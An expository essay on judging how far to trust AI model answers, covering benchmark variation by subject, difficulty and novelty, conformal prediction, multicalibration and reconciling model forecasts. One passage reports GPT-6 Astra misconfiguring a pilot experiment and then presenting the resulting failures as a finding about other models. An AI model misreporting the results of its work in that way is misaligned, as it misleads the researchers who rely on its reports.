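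Results on tests of factual knowledge also vary by subject. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions from six fields without giving them documents or tools. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 did best in business; and Grok 4 did best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The index used for these rankings adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer.

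Declining matters because a user who has received an answer already knows that the model didn't decline. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of all the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% wrongly. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 44% of GPT-5's were right, compared with 54% of Claude's. GPT-5 therefore had the higher accuracy, but the answers it gave were less likely to be right. Newer models do much better. In the later standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which implies that about 74% of its right-or-wrong answers were right.

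A single model's accuracy can also vary widely between subjects. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 mostly older open-weight models in 14 domains, and each model's accuracy was at least 19 points higher in its best domain than in its worst. The models had similar strengths and weaknesses. When each model's domains are ranked by accuracy, the median correlation between two models' rankings is 0.858, where 1 would mean an identical order. Someone with no record for a new model could therefore roughly guess its weak subjects from those of related models, although newer models may not follow the same pattern.

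*Know2Guess* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 scores of 0.72 for common sense, 0.68 for science and only 0.25 for medicine. The score depends both on whether the model answers correctly and on whether it declines questions it should decline, so 0.25 doesn't mean that three quarters of its medical answers were wrong. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, one change of prompt raised Llama-3-8B's total score by 0.09, while its accuracy on the questions it was supposed to answer fell from 41% to 37%.

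Even a single subject such as law or medicine may be too broad a reference class. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and court precedents that models cited in written exam answers, and judged 14.8% of the references to laws and 66.9% of the references to precedents to be hallucinations, a category that included misquotations. A lawyer who knew only the combined rate would trust the cited laws too little and the precedents far too much.

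A model's reliability within a subject can also vary with the language of the question. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on Nigerian statistics in five languages, with 100 questions in each. The leading models did best in English, then in Nigerian Pidgin, then in Hausa and Igbo, and worst in Yorùbá. This order matches the amount of web text available in each language. Two smaller models adapted for Nigerian users did far worse throughout. A Yorùbá speaker who also knows English might therefore get a better answer by asking in English. Switching languages changes the reference class because it changes how the model produces the answer.

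Users can usually tell the subject and language of a question before they ask it. They can see the type of legal citation only when the answer arrives, but that is still before anyone has checked it. This makes such classes very useful in practice. The user with a question about two medicines can see that it concerns drug interactions, so she should consider the assistant's 65% rate on that subject as well as its 92% average.

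### Difficulty

Questions about drug interactions differ in difficulty, and the 65% may average very different success rates. Suppose the assistant's 13 correct answers out of 20 included nine of ten about common pairs of medicines and four of ten about rare pairs. A user who needs 90% reliability would act on an answer about a common pair but not on one about a rare pair, though ten answers are too few to be confident of either rate.

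The research group METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's results and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that the leading models of the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so those lengths are out of date, but the method still works.

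To see how to read such a curve, suppose a model succeeds at 50% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 80% of tasks that take two hours. On the kind of curve METR uses, its odds of success are then eight hours divided by the length of the task. It succeeds at 94% of half-hour tasks (odds of 16 to 1) and 25% of 24-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 3). Someone who needs a 90% success rate should give it only tasks that would take a person less than about 53 minutes, so a headline figure of "eight hours" would mislead that user.

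Difficulty can also explain differences that seem to come from the subject. Suppose that 10% of the law questions in a record are hard and 60% of the medical questions are. A model that gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard questions right in both fields will score 94.2% in law and 75.2% in medicine. The gap comes entirely from the share of hard questions. In Salmon's terms, subject is statistically irrelevant within the class of hard questions, since dividing that class by subject doesn't change the rate. But a user who asks a medical question and doesn't know how hard it is should still use the medical rate, because the subject is her best evidence of difficulty.

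One could try to measure difficulty more finely. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed rating each question on 18 scales of what it demands, such as reasoning or specialized knowledge. They used the ratings to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, and these predictions were more accurate than ones based on the question's text, especially on new kinds of tests. The reference class is then the set of questions with similar demands, whatever their subject. This class also satisfies Salmon's restriction, because one can rate a question before knowing whether the model got it right.

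How hard a task is for people may not match how hard it is for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could solve. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Most people would find it much easier to learn the software than to solve the mathematics. The comparison is imperfect, because the computer tasks took the model about 40 minutes each and one slip can spoil a long task. Still, someone who judged the model's chances by how impressive a task sounds would probably expect it to score higher on OSWorld 2.0.

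Hong and her colleagues describe a mistake that shows the same mismatch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher capable of designing the experiment would probably have noticed that the set-up caused the failures.

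Another approach is to define difficulty by what models get wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. This keeps a test useful as models improve, but it also makes a score of 67% a poor guide to how well a model answers the questions people ordinarily ask. Whether sorting questions by outcome also breaks Salmon's restriction depends on whose outcomes are used. "Questions this model gets wrong" is no use for predicting its next answer, but a user could learn that three other models disagree about her question before she checks the answer she has. Their disagreement would be a reason for caution, though agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because models that are weak in the same subjects may also make the same mistakes.

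Whether a user can recognize a hard question depends a good deal on what she knows. A programmer can estimate how long a task would take her, while a patient may have no idea which pairs of medicines are rare. Test designers can also misjudge difficulty. *Know2Guess* sorts questions into zones in advance, but notes that the order of the zones may not match their difficulty for a given model. Zhao cites an earlier study in which people checking model answers missed some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. So checking may work worst on the class of questions where a model most needs it. Defining a reference class around a model's weaknesses may also become harder as models improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors and hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

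### Novelty

A model may have seen a question, or one very like it, in its training text. It can then answer from memory, so a record full of such questions may overstate how well it will do on new ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test introduced in 2024, collects contest problems with their dates. In its early results, one DeepSeek model did far worse on problems published after the model's release than on older ones, so "programming problems" was too broad a reference class for that model.

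Researchers can also alter familiar problems. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics problems and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still works on one version, but a small change to the wording makes it fail on the other. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the problems that needed a new method. The new methods may be harder, which could explain part of the drop. But some models also applied the familiar method even though it no longer worked, as one would expect if they were relying on resemblance to problems they had seen.

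Familiarity comes in degrees. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, bases half of its research questions on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with between 5 and 30. The highly cited papers probably appear many times in a model's training text, and the others rarely. Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears there, but a reader can look them up before deciding how far to trust a summary.

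*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested whether models can predict the results of research, and its title states the main finding. A model's strong record on questions that science has already answered is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on questions that science hasn't. When the models answered in their own words, their predictions were least accurate in chemistry and physics. The paper suggests this is because these fields are more specialized and share fewer concepts with the models' general training text. If so, novelty explains part of the apparent effect of domain.

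Novelty is the hardest of the three features for a user to judge. She usually knows when an event happened or a medicine came on the market, and can compare that date with the end of the model's training. She can then rule out that the model remembers a fact from last week, but she can't assume it remembers an older one. A question that seems original to her may also closely resemble thousands of others. She can't rely on the dates in a test to settle the matter either. Jackson and colleagues preferred recent facts, but fewer than 2% of their questions first became answerable in 2025, so their results are weak evidence of reliability on that year's events.

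A document can also remove the problem of novelty. Suppose one of the user's two medicines came on the market after the assistant's training ended. The assistant could only guess about it from similar drugs unless it had an up-to-date reference work to read. With that reference work, the relevant track record is how well the assistant reads unfamiliar documents. The user should still check that the reference work includes the new medicine.

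### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). These were open problems, so the model couldn't simply have remembered the solutions, and its results show that novelty of this kind doesn't guarantee failure.

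The success rate depends on which cases one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means the model produced a solution or some progress on roughly 9% of them. The full set of problems is the relevant class for a mathematician who wants to know whether the model will help with a similar problem it hasn't yet tried, but not for someone reading a posted manuscript, because most of the failed attempts never became manuscripts.

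Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, had been withdrawn after one day. That figure reflects only the errors someone had found and acted on by then, and checking a long proof can take specialists months. The true share of manuscripts with a serious error could be much higher, but the withdrawals alone can't show how much higher.

About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's article *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That is roughly 325 of the 722 manuscripts. A checker verifies every step of the proof it receives, so a sign error in any of those steps would make the check fail. The remaining risk is that the code proves something slightly different from what the manuscript states, or covers only part of it. A single reliability rate for all 722 would make the manuscripts without code look safer than they are,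 so a reader should judge the two groups separately. The reader can tell which group a manuscript is in before checking any of the mathematics.

The three withdrawn manuscripts may not be independent evidence. If they shared a calculation, a single wrong sign could have spoiled all three. Such overlap is likely, because there are almost two manuscripts for each problem. A reader should then distrust any manuscript that uses the same calculation far more than the figure of 3 in 722 suggests, but the withdrawals are much weaker evidence about manuscripts on unrelated problems.

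## Narrow classes, small samples and predictions made in bulk

"Drug interactions with a document open" describes the user's question better than "all answers" does, but the assistant's record contains far fewer checked answers of that kind. Statisticians can measure how much uncertainty this lack of data adds to an estimate of reliability. When a source makes many predictions, they can also remove much of the conflict between classes.

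### The price of a narrower class

The 95% intervals for the invented record widen as the class narrows, from 90–94% for all 1,000 answers to 34–100% for the two answers about drug interactions with a document open. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many answers, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

Wilson's method excludes any true rate that would make the observed rate too surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate in *n* answers has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the method excludes *p* if the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations away. With a true rate of 34% and two answers, the standard deviation is about 0.34. The observed rate of 100% is 0.66 higher, or about 1.96 standard deviations, so the interval starts at 34%. The method uses an approximation that is rough for such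 a small sample. An exact calculation starts the interval at 16%, because a source with that true rate would get both answers right only 2.5% of the time.

An interval shows how precisely people know a class's rate, but not whether that rate suits the new claim. The rate for the whole record is very precise and could still be badly wrong for drug interactions. To compare classes, the user has to count both kinds of error. Suppose the claim's own class has a true rate of *p\**, and she estimates it by the observed rate in some class *S*, which has a true rate of *p*_S and *n* checked answers. If those answers are an independent random sample from *S*, her expected squared error is

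(*p*_S − *p\**)² + *p*_S(1 − *p*_S)/*n*.

The first term is the error from using a class with a different rate, and checking more answers from that class doesn't reduce it. The second term is the error from chance, which shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose the true rate is 0.92 for the whole record and 0.65 for drug interactions. Using the 1,000 answers gives an expected squared error of 0.073, nearly all of it from the 27-point difference between the rates. Using the 20 answers about drug interactions gives 0.011, so the narrow class is better. If the true rate for drug interactions were 0.88, the narrow class would give an error of 0.0053 and the whole record 0.0017. The user would then do better to ignore the subject of her question, even though it affects the success rate. She would need at least 64 checked answers about drug interactions before the narrow class became the better choice.

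The same formula can compare all five classes. Suppose the rates in the record are true, except that the assistant's true rate for drug interactions with a document open is 80%.

| Class she uses | Rate | Checked | Error from a different rate | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92% | 1,000 | 0.0144 | 0.0001 | 0.0145 |
| Medicine | 85% | 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0031 |
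| Drug interactions | 65% | 20 | 0.0225 | 0.0114 | 0.0339 |
| Document open, any field | 95% | 300 | 0.0225 | 0.0002 | 0.0227 |
| Drug interactions, document open | 80% | 2 | 0 | 0.0800 | 0.0800 |

The class that matches her question exactly does worst because it contains only two answers. The medicine class does best only because its rate happens to be close to the true rate of 80%. If the true rate were 95%, the class of answers given with a document open would do best.

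In practice she doesn't know *p\**, and estimating it from the same small sample can mislead her because chance tends to exaggerate the differences between observed rates. The squared gap between 92% and 65% is 0.073, and chance would account for about 0.012 of it on average, so most of this gap is probably real. She couldn't conclude the same about a gap of four points, since the observed rate in 20 answers typically varies by six or seven points by chance.

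One response is to use a model selection method such as the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of categories. By this criterion, it is better to separate drug interactions from the rest of medicine, but slightly worse to divide them again by whether a document was open. Another response is to pool the classes by moving the narrow rate toward the broad one. For example, giving the overall rate the weight of 20 extra answers would put the rate for drug interactions at 78.5%.

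### Guarantees for individuals and for groups

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies how far a better method could avoid this trade-off and give a guarantee for each case when a doctor predicts a numerical outcome. The doctor might tell a patient to expect a new drug to lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. If this is a 95% interval, 95% of such predictions should be correct, but that rate could be an average over all patients or a guarantee for each one.

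Statisticians can guarantee the average with a method called split conformal prediction. They fit a model to half of the past patients and measure how far its predictions miss for the other half. If the second half has 99 patients, they rank the 99 errors by size and use the 95th smallest as the margin around each new prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is within the margin at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model gives wide intervals. The method assumes only that the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones.

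The guarantee still allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that such patients are rare enough and the predictions for everyone else are accurate enough to compensate. A patient aged 22 would prefer a guarantee of 95% for people exactly like her. But any method that gives this guarantee for every possible population must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost all patients, except those whose exact recorded features have a positive probability. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

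Some features, such as weight, vary continuously, so the data will almost certainly include nobody who matches the new patient in every detail. People with exactly her features might respond to the drug completely differently, and no amount of data on other people can rule this out. Without an assumption that excludes this possibility, only an unlimited interval is safe.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The doctor could meet this crudely by using 99.5% intervals for everyone. Only 0.5% of all the intervals would then miss, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of patients, the intervals for that tenth would be right 95% of the time. Their main theorem is that no method can make the average interval essentially shorter than such crude solutions do. If the errors follow a bell curve,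 a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% one, which some doctors might accept. But the extra length grows quickly for smaller groups or when extreme errors are more common. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 199 patients in the second half of the data to give a finite 99.5% interval, compared with 19 for a 95% interval.

Useful guarantees are possible when someone chooses the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, the doctor can calculate a separate margin for each. If they do overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate each group's margin and give every patient the largest one among the groups she belongs to. Her interval is then wide enough for all of those groups, but the method doesn't decide which one is right for her. A cautious user might similarly act on the lowest of several success rates.

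But the collection of groups can't be too rich. Suppose it includes every group of patients whose recorded features are close to one another. The method then works well if there are many times more patients than features. If there are more than twice as many features as patients, the crude way is again the only way to achieve a version of the guarantee that also covers slightly more general kinds of data.

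The question about two medicines has only two possible outcomes, so a prediction can't be infinitely long. The equivalent is a prediction that the answer is either right or wrong. Estimating probabilities has similar limits. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists impossibility results for the average outcome among cases with exactly the same features. When the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, that average is the individual probability.

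Doctors can still get close to the individual guarantee by collecting enough data, if they can assume that similar patients respond similarly. But they have to decide which differences between patients are small, and someone comparing questions about medicines has to make the same decision about the questions.

### A reliability figure for a language model

Conformal prediction also works for systems that answer questions in words. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses it to give an AI system a single "reliability level" for a task. One asks the system each question several times, perhaps ten, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the most frequent. A person then marks this top answer right or wrong for each question in a random batch of 50 to 100. The reliability level is the number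 of correct top answers divided by one more than the number of questions, so 47 correct out of 50 gives 47/51, or 92%.

Mouzouni tested five older models. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8%. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 66.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Anyone who can send a model questions can use the method, without access to the model's internal workings. Checking an answer is also usually quicker than writing one.

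Like other averages, the reliability level can be much higher than the rate in one subject. It is also less certain than "certification" might suggest. On average over all the batches a person might check, it is slightly below the true rate, but a particular batch can contain unusually few errors. A system that is right only 85% of the time would get at least 47 out of 50 right in about 5% of batches.

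The published reliability level also describes the most frequent of several answers, while most users ask a question only once. Suppose each run of a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If 70% of runs are right, the most frequent of 11 answers is right 92% of the time. If 40% are right, it is right only 25% of the time, because most runs then give the wrong answer. Anyone who relies on the published level should therefore use the system as the testers did.

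### Deep networks and the choice of class

In Mouzouni's method, people choose the class by deciding what counts as a task. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that a computer can sometimes make this choice. He starts with Charles Shonubi, whom officials caught at New York's Kennedy airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, in effect using a class containing only Shonubi. After an appeals court rejected the result for lack of "specific evidence," analysts used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. They could also have used all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors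 on the George Washington Bridge, which was his day job.

Edward Cheng and James Franklin both proposed treating the choice of a reference class as a choice of statistical model. Each feature that defines a class becomes a variable, and the best class is the one defined by the variables of the best model. Buchholz thinks this works when there are few variables but fails when there are thousands. A model that uses all of them can overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of its data and does badly on new cases, while one that uses only a few will leave out features that matter.

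Deep neural networks often avoid this dilemma. They contain many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Buchholz cites work by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues which found that as such models grow, their errors on new cases first fall and then rise, as expected from overfitting. But once a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, enlarging it further can reduce the errors again. This may be because the usual training method favors simple solutions, which give little or no weight to irrelevant features.

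Buchholz connects this to the older rules for choosing a class. A network that uses thousands of features starts from a very narrow class, as Reichenbach advised, and a large dataset provides the reliable statistics he also required. By ignoring irrelevant features, the network also approaches Salmon's homogeneity. Buchholz concludes that deep networks can overcome some instances of the problem, such as classifying images. He doesn't extend this conclusion to cases where training gets stuck on a poor solution or tiny changes to the input cause errors. He is also concerned only with accurate prediction, which doesn't require the network's classes to make sense to people.

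Roth and Tolbert point out that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions about the same case, and they regard this as strong evidence against Buchholz's conclusion. If one network gives a patient a 20% chance of returning to the hospital and another gives 60%, the doctor again has two figures and no reason to prefer either. Buchholz could reply that he promised only a well-justified solution that may be correct, not the one correct class. But that doesn't help the doctor, since both figures may be well justified in this sense.

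The objection's force depends on how accurate the networks are. When two networks classify a picture differently, at least one of them is wrong. Two networks that are each right about 99% of pictures therefore disagree on at most 2% of them, while two that are each right about 80% can disagree on up to 40%. So Buchholz's view is most plausible for tasks like recognizing objects, where networks can be almost perfect, and much less plausible for predicting hospital readmissions or smuggled heroin, where even the best predictions are often wrong.

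### Predictions that fit many classes at once

Roth and Tolbert look for a model that fits many classes instead of trying to pick the right one. In their terms, a model is consistent with a class if its average prediction there is within a small tolerance, ε, of the observed rate. It is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in a chosen collection. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 and showed how to achieve it with limited data. Homogeneity is stricter because it concerns every possible way of dividing a class, and no finite record could confirm it.

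The method is to look for a class in which the model's average is wrong and shift all its predictions there by the size of the error. Suppose a model gives each of the assistant's 1,000 answers a 92% chance of being correct. For the 20 answers about drug interactions, the observed rate is 65%, so the first repair lowers those 20 predictions by 27 points. For the 300 answers with a document open, the average prediction is now 91.8% and the observed rate is 95%, so the second repair raises those 300 predictions by 3.2 points. This slightly raises the average for drug interactions again, to 65.3%, which is close enough if the tolerance is one point. (Twenty answers are really too few for this. They serve only to show the arithmetic.)

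A model can need only a limited number of such repairs of any given size, because each one lowers its Brier score, which can't fall below zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the outcomes. If a class contains a fraction μ of all cases and the model's average prediction there is wrong by Δ, the repair lowers the score by μΔ². The first repair lowers it by 0.0015 (0.02 × 0.27²), from 0.0736 to 0.0721.

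Adding more classes to the collection takes little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Rare classes take much more. If 2% of questions are about drug interactions, a random sample needs about 50,000 checked answers to include 1,000 on that topic.

The two repairs give the user's answer a 68% chance of being correct. This is one reasonable compromise between 65% and 95%, but other figures are also consistent with the two classes. The two methods compared in connection with Höltgen's account gave her answer 100% and 50%, and both were calibrated on the same two classes. More classes would rule out some of these figures, but with limited data there will usually be several multicalibrated models that give different probabilities for the same case.

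### Making two models agree

The worry is that these differences might be common. Roth and Tolbert say the reference class problem arises "at scale" when two models are both consistent with every class in the collection, yet their predictions differ by more than ε in at least a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.05, the predictions differ by more than five percentage points in at least 5% of cases. A hospital with two such models would send nurses to different patients depending on which model it used.

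The solution is to treat the cases on which the models disagree as a new reference class, an approach that *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) works out in detail. Suppose two models estimate the probability that each of 10,000 answers is correct, and their estimates differ by more than five percentage points on 1,600 of them.

| Answers on which they disagree | Model A | Model B | Actually correct |
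|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, A higher | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| 600 answers, B higher | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The procedure separates the cases where A is higher from those where B is higher, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Across all 1,600 cases, A's average would be 79% and B's 74%, which hides most of the disagreement. In the first 1,000 cases, the averages are 20 points apart, so at least one must be at least ten points from the observed rate, whatever that rate is. The observed rate here is 72%, so A is off by 18 points and B by two.

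The repair lowers A's predictions for those 1,000 cases by 18 points, which reduces its Brier score by 0.0032. A and B are now two points apart on those cases. In the other 600 cases, both are wrong by ten points. Repairing A leaves the models ten points apart, so the procedure repairs B too. After three repairs, the models agree to within five points everywhere, and both are more accurate than before.

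The argument works for any two models, A and B. If they differ by more than ε in at least a fraction ε of cases, then either the cases where A is higher or those where B is higher make up at least ε/2 of the total. In that group, at least one model's average prediction must be wrong by more than ε/2. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. So two equally accurate models that often disagree can't both be impossible to improve, because at least one can be improved where they disagree.

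Roth and Tolbert illustrate the cost with two models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1. They want the models to agree to within five points in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds. If *E* is the limit on the Brier score and δ is the permitted chance of failure, the number of rounds scales as

*E*/ε³ = 0.1/0.05³ = 800,

and the number of checked cases scales as

√*E* × ln(1/δ)/ε^3.5 = √0.1 × ln(20)/0.05^3.5 ≈ 34,000.

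The preprint and the published article give the same formulas, but "scales as" means that both leave out constant factors, so 800 and 34,000 aren't actual requirements. The detailed version by Roth and colleagues includes the constants and limits the number of rounds for the same example to 25,600. That is still very little work for a computer, and most pairs of models should need far fewer rounds.

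The missing constant matters more for the data, since checking tens of thousands of cases can be expensive. The figure of 34,000 also depends on special techniques for reusing the same cases in many rounds without being misled by chance patterns. With fresh cases in every round, the figure is about 960,000. Halving ε for greater precision multiplies the 34,000 by about 11. However, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person.

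In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five standard datasets, including records of criminal defendants and applicants for credit. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions, and the procedure quickly made each pair's predictions almost identical. They also used it to combine many models one after another. If one model is accurate for a sufficiently large minority group and the others aren't, the combined model keeps that accuracy, but averaging the predictions might lose it.

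### What agreement leaves open

The guarantees require checked cases that come from the same population as the new ones and that neither model was trained on. A hospital can often meet these conditions by waiting to see which patients return. They are harder to meet for an AI assistant whose users ask new kinds of questions and whose developer keeps updating it. If people have checked only the easy answers, two models can come to agree on those and still both be wrong about the hard ones.

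Two models can also make the same predictions and share the same error. Suppose both give every answer in the invented record a 92% chance of being correct, which is 27 points too high for drug interactions. Reconciliation would leave them unchanged because it only settles disagreements between the available models. To find the error, someone would still have to recognize that the topic matters and include drug interactions in the collection of classes.

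A small class can also contain most of the remaining disagreement. Roth and colleagues prove that if two models differ by more than ε in less than a fraction α of cases, their averages in a class of size μ can differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 0.05, the averages can differ by at most 15 points in a class containing half of all cases. For drug interactions, which are 2% of the record, the formula gives 255 points, more than the largest possible difference of 100. The two models could therefore agree on 95% of questions and disagree on every question about drug interactions. Limiting the difference in that class to ten points would require reducing α to 0.001 with ε unchanged.

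Forecasters can agree completely and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which rain has a 50% chance every day, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, each day's probability of rain is 1 or 0, but weather records would look the same in both. Two forecasters who know only the date could agree on 50% in either world. If a third forecaster then predicted new days more accurately, the first two would have to admit that their model was wrong, so any agreement may turn out to be temporary.

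The procedure also doesn't treat a person differently when the models still disagree about him. Roth and colleagues call him Kasey and suppose that the models agree about 99% of people but not about him. The rarity of his situation won't comfort Kasey, but they suggest that it makes special treatment practical, such as sending his case to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favorable to him. A hospital could do the same by having a pharmacist check any answer about which two models disagree. But the guarantee that such cases are rare applies only to the population from which the checked cases came. In a clinic that asks mostly about drug interactions, the models could disagree about most questions.
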